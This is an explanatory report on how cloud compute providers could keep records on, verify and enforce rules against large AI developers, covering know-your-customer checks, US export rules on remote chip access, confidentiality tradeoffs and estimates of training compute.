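# How compute providers could verify AI customers' activity and enforce rules, and what that costs in confidentiality

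## Compute providers and the roles they could take in AI oversight

Compute providers are firms that supply large-scale computing power ("compute") for AI work, mostly from specialised chips in data centers. A provider can see who uses its machines and how heavily, and it can cut off a user's access. Since 2023, researchers have argued that governments should use providers to check some of what their largest AI customers tell regulators and to restrict customers that break the rules. Later proposals have taken up the version in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford.

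### How developers come by their compute

A developer trains a model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over a large body of data. It then serves the model by running the finished version each time a user sends a request, which is called inference. Training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable in existence, takes tens of thousands of chips or more, normally in one place with fast links between them. A developer that buys its own must pay for land, power, cooling and the chips before training anything. Many rent instead through Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), commonly called the cloud, in which the provider supplies hardware over a network and the customer decides what to run on it. Each computing task the customer runs is called a workload.

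The provider's software takes the customer's order, assigns machines to it, and logs how many machines the customer had and for how long, for billing. Other software monitors power draw and network traffic to detect faults. All of this is usage data, meaning data about a workload other than its code and content. Providers' terms of service generally bar staff from looking at the code and content without the customer's permission, except to maintain the machines or when legally compelled.

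Some AI developers rent most of their compute, while others use their parent company's. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use in-house compute from their parent companies. Some firms both develop AI and rent out compute. SpaceX, for example, has its own AI developer, SpaceXAI, and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft also rents some compute from smaller cloud firms and then rents it to its own customers, so the provider a customer contracts with does not always operate the data center.

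A few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate misses some chips, but a regulator who dealt with these five companies and a handful of others would cover most of the hardware.

### Why the provider sits in the middle

A regulator checking whether a developer has followed a rule relies mostly on what the developer reports. Heim and colleagues start from this weakness and expect developers to have growing incentives to obscure what they do. A compute provider offers a second source of information. It typically serves several developers, which saves the regulator some work, and it can sort its customers by size, since only the largest could be building a frontier model.

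A cloud provider can also withdraw the computing power it supplies, which is harder to do with chips that a government has already allowed out of the country. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export rules govern where a chip first goes but give no direct control over where its buyer sends it next. A cloud provider can keep restricting access by location for as long as the rental lasts.

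The usual model for these roles is banking. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep records, identify their customers, and act against illicit transfers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government extend the duty to identify customers to compute providers, an idea Microsoft had also put forward. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish a customer's identity, ownership and risk. Airlines have similar duties to record and identify passengers and, in specified cases, to refuse to let them board.

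Oversight through compute providers has one advantage over oversight through banks, because far fewer firms can supply frontier-scale compute than can offer bank accounts. But compute providers see less of the activity being regulated. A bank sees the transfer, its size and the parties to it, which are what money-laundering law covers, while a compute provider sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Some AI rules depend on the quantity of compute, but others concern the data a developer trained on or the safety tests it ran, and the evidence for those is in code and data that the provider does not look at.

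### Four roles and one training run

Heim and colleagues suggest that a compute provider could act as a securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, it guards the premises, hardware and network, which helps protect the customer's model weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Providers already do this, and customers want them to. Heim and colleagues judge current protection adequate against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed ones.

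The other three roles can work against the customer's wishes. Suppose, for example, that the law requires a developer to notify the government before it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications). Executive Order 14110, a US order issued in 2023 and since revoked, set a reporting threshold at that level. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. The developer in this example rents that many chips, tells the provider that it will train several smaller models, each under the threshold, and does not notify the government.

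A provider that only keeps records stores the number of chips used, the hours and the account holder's identity, without drawing conclusions from them. If officials suspect a year later that somebody secretly trained a very large model, and they have the legal authority to request the records, they can use them to link the usage to a real company. This role requires the least change to what providers already do. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates it highly feasible because providers already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance. A later review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also concludes that existing provider data covers the core indicators a regulator would need.

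A provider can verify a developer's declaration by comparing it with the developer's actual usage. Machines working on one model exchange data with one another throughout the run, whereas several separate small runs should appear as separate clusters of traffic. If the pattern does not match the declaration, the provider can ask the developer for an explanation and refer the case to the regulator if the answer is unsatisfactory. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activity and continuous monitoring for riskier activity.

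A provider can enforce a notice requirement by withholding chips until the developer proves that it has given notice. The paper describes this gate under both verification and enforcement, which makes sense because reading the proof is a check and refusing the chips without it is a sanction. A provider can also enforce rules later and more mildly, for example by slowing a workload or pausing it until an approval arrives.

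The gate needs very little information to operate. A provider can see from the order that 60,000 chips for 90 days could carry a training run past the threshold, so it could demand proof of notice based on size alone. But that would hold up customers who have nothing to notify, because serving users does not count towards a training threshold. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and training, according to reported figures that Epoch AI uses. Providers need verification to tell these uses apart. A provider that enforces without it will either stop lawful business or let too much through.

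Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from all four roles. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only when an authority asks, or a law might require it to report every very large run as it happens. They think that handing over records only on request will be the right arrangement for much of the data.

The EU already has a notification duty like the one in the example. Under *Article 52* of its AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting a compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces developers' obligations from 2 August 2026 and can impose fines. Article 52 gives compute providers no role in this process. If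 a developer doesn't notify it, the Commission may classify the model itself once it becomes aware of the model, and a scientific panel can send it alerts. A compute provider that verified its customers' activity would add a comparison with data center records, which the article doesn't provide for.

### Why checking and punishing are separate powers

Heim and colleagues say enforcement works best alongside verification, but they call it crucial to keep the two distinct. A provider that finds a violation does not have to punish the developer itself. It might report the developer to the authorities and leave the rest to, for example, the US Department of Justice. A provider may also have to cut off a customer for reasons its own checks did not uncover, such as intelligence from a law enforcement agency or a regulator's refusal to license the developer.

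Microsoft's dealings with a unit of the Israeli Ministry of Defense show how a provider can enforce its rules using outside information. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that, according to several people, the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store files of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit that use. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled specified storage and AI services for the unit. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, without opening the customer's content. They found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith credited the Guardian's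 sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

The rule in this case was a contract term and the service was largely storage, so the case differs considerably from a frontier training run. It does show that a provider can act on usage data and a tip. It also suggests that much may depend on the tip, since Microsoft held the consumption records all along and, by Smith's account, the press report prompted the review.

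### Whose secrets are at stake

Smith writes of the "privacy rights of our customers", but the customer was a ministry, and the interest Microsoft protected by not accessing its files is better called confidentiality. Confidentiality covers a customer's secrets, such as code, model weights and business plans, while privacy covers personal data about individuals. The individuals in this case were the people whose calls the unit was said to be storing. By respecting the ministry's confidentiality, Microsoft limited what it could learn about an alleged invasion of those people's privacy.

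Heim and colleagues argue that their proposal raises fewer privacy problems than one might fear, because it concerns a small number of frontier AI corporations, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect personal data much more strictly than company data. This seems right for chip counts and power readings. The argument is weaker for identity checks, which involve employees' names and documents, and for workloads that serve a model to the public, which include whatever users type.

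Having a small set of very large customers makes the confidentiality problem worse, because these firms have the most valuable secrets. Some of them also rent from competitors. Google supplies chips to Anthropic while Google DeepMind builds rival models, and SpaceX is in the same position with SpaceXAI. These providers already hold enough usage data to bill their customers. A duty to analyse that data and work out when a customer is training a large model would require them to produce information that would be useful to their own labs.

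The main difficulty is that checks that detect more violations also expose more confidential information. Chip counts and hours of use reveal little beyond a customer's scale, and they give the provider only an upper limit on what the customer could have trained. Power and network readings can indicate whether a model is being trained or is in service, but they also reveal something about how the developer works. At present, someone has to see the code or the data to confirm which dataset went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep a machine's operator from reading what runs on it, might one day change that. For now, regulators have to choose between missing some violations and asking developers to trust a provider, and perhaps a government, with their most closely guarded information.

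### A proposal for very large customers

Heim and colleagues say their proposal is a conceptual model, not a policy blueprint ready for use, and they leave the international legal questions largely open. It covers only customers whose compute use puts them in a position to develop or deploy frontier AI, which leaves out individuals and small firms. It also excludes services that only give access to a ready-made model. In-house data centers are included, so a company cannot avoid oversight by claiming that it is not a customer.

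Oversight stays limited to frontier developers only if the threshold rises as the industry's compute grows. Sixty thousand H100s would have been more than half of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2023. Two years later, they were under 4% of OpenAI's compute and about a tenth of that of SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates. A separate Epoch AI analysis in May 2026 found that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so other customers may well have clusters of this size. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore cover more firms each year. The paper calls for constant re-evaluation for this reason, but whoever revises the threshold must decide again which customers give up some confidentiality.

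Others have since taken up parts of the model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adopts its method of counting compute and would have providers report every customer's total twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. A US government rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips for large-scale remote use by companies tied to China and certain other countries, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*. Neither step resolves a gap in the technical case. Software can sort workloads accurately when customers cooperate, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested how well it works when a customer disguises the work.

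## The duties US law has placed on compute providers

A law that makes compute providers check or restrict their customers has to specify whom it covers, what triggers the duty, how much the provider must know, and what the provider must then do. A developer that wants to hide a training run can exploit vagueness on any of these points. The US government has drafted such duties several times since 2023. Its first attempts dealt with AI safety and computer crime and required little of providers. The 2026 measures come from export control and are much stricter, but their purpose is to keep China and other rivals from using American chips. A developer elsewhere could skip every safety test without triggering them.

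### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models on their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total capacity. The provisional thresholds were the 10^26 operations mentioned earlier for a model and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second in one data center for a cluster. A cluster of that size running at its peak would reach the model threshold in under twelve days.

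A cloud firm with such a cluster therefore had to report that the cluster existed, but not who was using it. A separate part of the order covered customers, but only foreign ones. It told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking.

The Commerce Department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. Much of it came from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which responded to foreign hackers renting American servers under false identities. Each US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have needed a written customer identification programme for working out which customers were foreign, collecting details such as name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and verifying customers' identities. Providers would have had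 to hold their foreign resellers to the same standard. Under a newer requirement, a provider that knew a foreign customer was carrying out a covered AI training run would have had 15 days to report it to the department.

The proposal would have required providers to keep records on their foreign customers, but to verify only those customers' identities. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers and providers had duties to report, but that nobody had a method for checking the reports and the government had no general power to halt a training run. The proposal would have let the department prohibit or restrict accounts connected with malicious cyber activity abroad, an enforcement power unrelated to whether a developer had filed its reports.

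In the earlier example, a developer rents 60,000 chips and declares several small runs. If the developer is American, the proposal gives its provider no duty at all. If it is foreign, the provider must verify its identity, but must report the large run only if it knows about it. A provider that takes the declaration at face value doesn't know about the run, so it can reduce what it has to report by looking less at its own usage data.

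### From AI policy to export control

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the order's reporting duties. The Commerce Department had taken comments on the customer-identification proposal until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left in place the older order behind the identity checks. The department could therefore have finalized the identity checks alone, but it appears not to have done so by December 2026.

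Five days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), officials would have weighed the security requirements the recipient had agreed to, which would have given some foreign data centers a legal duty to act as securers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

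By then, companies that could not buy the chips had found they could rent them. An export rule of October 2023 barred unlicensed shipments to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and that data centers there supplied computing power to customers in China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also describes Chinese companies renting capacity in Southeast Asia that they could not have bought.

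In January 2026 BIS made customer screening a condition of some chip sales to China itself. Under the rule in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and the company that ends up with the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The operator must therefore verify its customers' identity and refuse those it should not serve, but the condition does not limit what an authorised customer trains. US officials must also rely on companies in China to do the screening, and they cannot readily inspect the results there.

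The rules on rental outside China remained unsettled. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on a narrower question, confirming that chips sent to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries still required a licence after the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement predated the rule and did not end with it. The guidance added that, "until further notice", bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop using their chips because of it.

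### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale (2026), in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

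The central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, with knowledge that they are going to a data center that gives a restricted company a large amount of computing power. BIS decides applications case by case. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. This applies wherever the company uses the chips from, so a Dublin subsidiary of a Beijing firm is restricted.

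The provision covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, including, as WilmerHale notes, those run by American cloud firms. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centers there. As far as this rule is concerned, a restricted company could therefore rent computing power in Virginia without its supplier needing a licence, though the supplier would need one to rent it the same computing power in Norway. This is an odd result for a measure meant to keep such companies from using American computing power, and it arises because the duty is based on export law.

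The trigger is access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip capability in US export rules. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The threshold is about 760 H100s by National Law Review's estimate, a little over 1% of the 60,000 in the example of a frontier training run. It is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy in a year without a licence. Because TPP measures speed, a week's rental counts the same as a year's.

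An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The firm says it is unclear whether an operator must also combine the access of separate restricted customers. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 500 H100s from the same operator would exceed the threshold only if their access were combined. The linking provision also seems not to cover a single customer that rents 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators, who cannot see one another's records.

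### What sellers and data centers must find out

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider could avoid its reporting duty by not looking, but the 2026 rule makes that much harder. "Knowledge" in US export law already includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day points out. The rule now spells out what a seller must do to show it lacked knowledge. The seller must obtain information from the foreign data center about its KYC checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a warning sign, and the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

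The question about control goes further than the definition of a restricted company, which depends on where the headquarters is. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from escaping the rules through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the wording as using "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership. Under that interpretation, a data center would need to understand its customers' shareholder agreements and voting rights, which a company register often doesn't show.

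Suppose a server maker sells 5,000 H100s to an operator in Norway, which will rent 1,000 of them to a start-up in Singapore. The operator's KYC check finds that the start-up's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The server maker now knows that the data center will give a restricted company more than 12 million TPP, so it needs a licence before it ships. It also needs one if the operator refuses to discuss its customers, unless it can resolve the question another way. If the start-up will rent only 500 chips, the sale can go ahead without a licence, but the server maker must warn the operator that going above the threshold later will require one. If the start-up then expands to 800 chips the next year, the operator must apply for a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

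The rule also covers customers' customers. According to the preamble, it applies when a data center serves an unrestricted customer that is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. Covering training stops a Chinese developer from avoiding the rule by hiring a foreign contractor to rent the chips. Providing models is a much broader category, which on its face could include a European AI developer that sells a restricted company access to a finished model. The preamble leaves open how much of that developer's rented compute would then count towards the threshold.

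To rule this out, a data center operator would have to know who its customer's own clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need to renegotiate contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to do the same with their own clients. An AI developer's client list is a business secret. Even with no one inspecting code, data or model weights, the rule would make the developer disclose at least part of that list to an operator that may sell competing AI services. The operator would then pass on enough to satisfy a hardware supplier, which has other customers in the same business.

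### Licences, reports and the exemption for recommender systems

Many data centers already had restricted customers when the rule came out. Operators that provide a "significant" volume of computing power to such customers and want to continue must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule does not define "significant", although WilmerHale infers that BIS means the 12 million threshold. Because the timing of a decision depends on how quickly officials work, an operator with a large Chinese customer would be prudent to plan for cutting the customer off in case the licence doesn't arrive in time.

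This kind of licence requirement is a gate like the one that Heim and colleagues proposed for notices. Without a licence, the seller withholds chips from the data center, and the data center withholds computing power from the customer. BIS can also act on information that neither the seller nor the data center has, by informing a company that specified items need a licence for particular recipients or destinations, whatever the company's own checks have found.

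National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says sellers are also expected to obtain and keep records of the data center's KYC checks. The companies give these records to BIS only when it asks for them. Regular reporting to the government is required only in special cases. For example, a separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted from there. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but only if the supplier sends BIS detailed product information every month.

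The other report has an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. BIS judges that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the data center provides the computing power exclusively for such systems and the exporter reports the arrangement. The definition WilmerHale quotes requires that a system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendation, and it excludes anything that generates new content.

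This exemption changes what a provider has to verify, because it depends on what the chips are doing. The rest of the rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it can use, which a provider can establish from ownership documents and its own order records. If a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 chips for product recommendations and then uses some of them at night to train a language model, it has moved from an exempt use to one that needs a licence, even though its order hasn't changed. Someone has to either be able to tell the two workloads apart or rely on what the retailer reports.

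The rule thus makes data centers and their suppliers record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, which goes well beyond the 2024 proposal. Its central provision does not make them securers. But very little of this work would help a regulator concerned with AI safety. BIS says it wants to stop restricted companies from training and running models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The rule addresses these AI dangers by identifying the companies and limiting their hardware. It does not require anyone to test a model, and a developer from an unrestricted country can train whatever it likes for its own use in the same data center. The 12 million threshold is far too low to single out frontier developers and makes sense only as a limit on rivals.

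The rule is useful for a safety scheme because it gives providers practice. They will have to trace ownership and count the chips each restricted customer can use, and they would need to do both under a rule like the one in Executive Order 14110.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS used to hold that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, according to earlier guidance quoted by WilmerHale. It reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user, since the chips stay where they are and only the results of the computation cross the border. Cloud companies relied on this position for years.

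The rule avoids the problem by regulating the chips' end use. If a data center starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", a category of transaction that export law already covers. On this view, the customer's rental is just a use of a controlled item. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones, which already required a restricted company to have a licence to receive the same chips.

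The argument is strongest at the point of sale. A server maker that ships chips abroad is exporting goods, and a licence requirement based on what the buyer will do with them is ordinary export control. The argument is much weaker for the operator in Norway whose customer expands from 500 chips to 800. That operator is only providing more of a service, and calling this a transfer of the chips comes close to regulating the service itself. WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for every part of the rule, and adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

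Critics can also point to BIS's past support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export-control law to remote access through cloud services. Congress has described the bill as an expansion of BIS's statutory authority, which the agency would not seem to need if it already had the power. This isn't conclusive, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, if only to avoid litigation. But together with the earlier guidance, it makes the new position look like a change of mind.

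In the preamble, BIS also claims that part of the ban has existed since 2023. It states that the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in a listed country "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where that entity receives the chips. BIS now reads the control as also covering chips exported on the entity's behalf, including cases where the entity is the sole or main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its total compute. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that read the control more narrowly to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

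This older control and the new one cover different customers. A Chinese company that rents all 700 H100s in a small data center is below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading the chips have needed a licence since 2023. A company that rents 40% of a data center with 50,000 chips is above the new threshold but outside the older control. Operators therefore have to work out each restricted customer's share of the site as well as how much computing power it can use.

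The text of the older control gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) some support for its claims about earlier deployments, because in ordinary English, chips bought to serve one tenant are bought for that tenant. But the regulation's example is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad, which runs the data center itself. National Law Review reports that renting appeared lawful at the time, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims "contestable". The May 2026 guidance is ambiguous because it said bona fide operators could continue only if their activities were otherwise consistent with the regulations, and BIS could now reply that serving a Chinese company as main customer never was.

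BIS's claim puts an operator that built a data center in Malaysia around one Chinese tenant in a difficult position, even if the claim is wrong. The operator could disclose the arrangement and admit a violation that a court might not recognise, or stay silent and risk a penalty if the court agrees with BIS. Any duties placed on providers for AI safety would have to cover American developers in American data centers, where there is no export to regulate, so they would need some other legal basis.

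The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the dispute by giving BIS explicit power over remote access from then on. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

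## Checking who the customer is and how much compute it uses

Providers can trace who owns a customer and count the chips it uses without seeing its code or data, and Heim and colleagues judge both checks feasible. The checks work best on a developer that rents under its own name from one provider. Most of the difficulty comes from developers with something to hide, which may use several names or providers.

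### Establishing who the customer is

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim adapt the steps of a KYC check from banking. Only customers above a compute threshold would go through it. The customer first supplies documents showing that it is a legal entity: proof of incorporation, a registered address, its articles of association, a tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider then compares these with government registers at home and abroad.

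The provider also has to identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it, directly or indirectly. If a fund owns a holding company that owns the customer, the provider must follow the chain until it reaches people. The control test matters because five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold. For every beneficial owner, the provider would collect a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document. This is personal data, so the identity check affects individuals' privacy much more than the developer's trade secrets.

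The customer must also explain in general terms what it wants the compute for, and whether it will rent any of it to others. A cloud firm that rents 40,000 chips and sublets them to twenty clients appears in the provider's records as one customer. Egan and Heim would have the provider investigate those clients where relevant. The 2026 export rule is similar. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as looking "through the direct customer" to the company that ultimately benefits.

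Compute providers would report to the government any customer that matches a high-risk profile. The suggested criteria include appearing on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, and asking for much more compute than developers typically use for today's most advanced models. An honest developer would meet the last criterion whenever it planned its next generation of models. This is probably intended, because Egan and Heim want the scheme to give officials early warning of sudden advances, but officials would have to treat such a report as information about the industry and not as a sign of wrongdoing.

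The check continues after the customer signs. Some customers buy compute in small amounts and cross the threshold months later, so Egan and Heim suggest alerts when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the check. They expect such cutoffs to be rare, because few customers use that much compute by accident. Two months later, Heim and Egan added in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider first.

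Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake many of the details providers collect at sign-up, and that AI tools already produce plausible photographs of false identity cards. For the largest customers, they point to "enhanced due diligence", the procedure banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners. These checks would be far too expensive for ordinary cloud accounts, but a million-dollar investigation would add less than 0.3% to the cost of renting the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 to be at least $350 million.

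### What banks learned

According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few institutions complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports from banks rose sharply, and so did evasion by their customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people began dividing their money into smaller amounts across several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

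A government that introduced KYC for compute should therefore expect the rule to have little effect until regulators penalise a provider, and customers to look for ways around it soon afterwards. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for whistleblowers. They also warn that officials would know much less about the technology than the firms they supervise, which makes it hard to notice when a provider is checking its customers poorly.

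Banking compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Checking compute customers should cost far less, because banks must identify every account holder, while this scheme would apply to a small number of customers. There are fewer providers too. Shortly before the 2023 executive order, the newsletter Interconnected reported that there were more than 4,000 American banks and only a handful of cloud firms that mattered for AI. Most of the large cloud firms already had banks as customers and knew what financial regulators required.

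Shell companies have made it hard for banks to identify their customers for decades, and compute providers would face the same problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a Treasury rule would help. The rule took effect in January 2024 and required companies registered in the US to tell the government who controlled them. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so a developer that hides behind an American shell company no longer has to file this information.

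*Interconnected* also disputed using the quantity of compute as the starting point for checks. It argued that officials would want to know if a terrorist group or a blacklisted company ran even a tiny workload on American chips, and it preferred constantly comparing customer lists with government blacklists. The disagreement is mostly about the rule's purpose. Quantity matters little for sanctions, which target particular people. A safety rule targets powerful models, and most of the developers that can build them are well-known companies that aren't on any blacklist. Screening every account to enforce a safety rule would collect a great deal of personal data about people who could never train such a model.

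### Counting operations

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used. The basic formula is:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that peak the workload achieves. It is usually well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

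For example, an Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (This is the "dense" figure, which excludes the speed-up from skipping zeros.) At 34% utilisation, it performs about 336 trillion operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^21 over 90 days (7.776 million seconds). Performing 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues say it takes around 60,000 chips, using the same 90 days and the same utilisation. The formula gives a lower number at the H100's published speed, and even a slower version of the chip, with a peak of about 756 trillion operations per second, raises it only to 50,000. At the published speed, a 60-day run would need about 57,000 chips, so their figure may come from a shorter run, though they do not say so. The earlier estimate by Heim and Egan, 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation,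 fits the formula well.

| Assumptions for a run of 10^26 operations on H100s | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 90 days, 34% utilisation | 38,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 60 days, 34% utilisation | 57,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 60 days, 40% utilisation | 49,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, 90 days, 34% utilisation | 19,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 90 days, 100% utilisation | 13,000 |

In the running example, a developer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days. With this correction, at 34% utilisation, it would cross the threshold after about 57 days and finish with nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A provider that questioned only orders of 60,000 chips or more would miss a customer that could cross the threshold in the same 90 days with 40,000.

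The table also shows how much the answer depends on the customer's choices. H100s run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that can train in the shorter format needs about half as many chips. A skilled engineering team also gets higher utilisation. The provider knows the number of chips and hours from its own bills, and according to Heim and colleagues a customer would find these figures very difficult or impossible to alter. But the provider has to guess the number format and the utilisation. If it assumes 34% utilisation and the customer achieves 45%, its estimate of the compute used will be about a quarter too low.

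Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate. The provider can calculate a firm upper limit on a customer's compute use by assuming 100% utilisation and the fastest number format the customer might plausibly use. A customer whose upper limit is below the threshold could not have crossed it. But because the limit is generous, it will also be above the threshold for many customers who came nowhere near it. It is therefore better suited to deciding which customers to question than to accusing any of them.

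The provider can get a better estimate by measuring the chips' activity. AI chips contain performance counters that record how many instructions they have executed. The flow of data in and out of a chip's memory also indicates how hard it is working. Taking these measurements usually requires privileged software on the machine. The provider may not be able to read the counters if the customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which the customer controls all the software.

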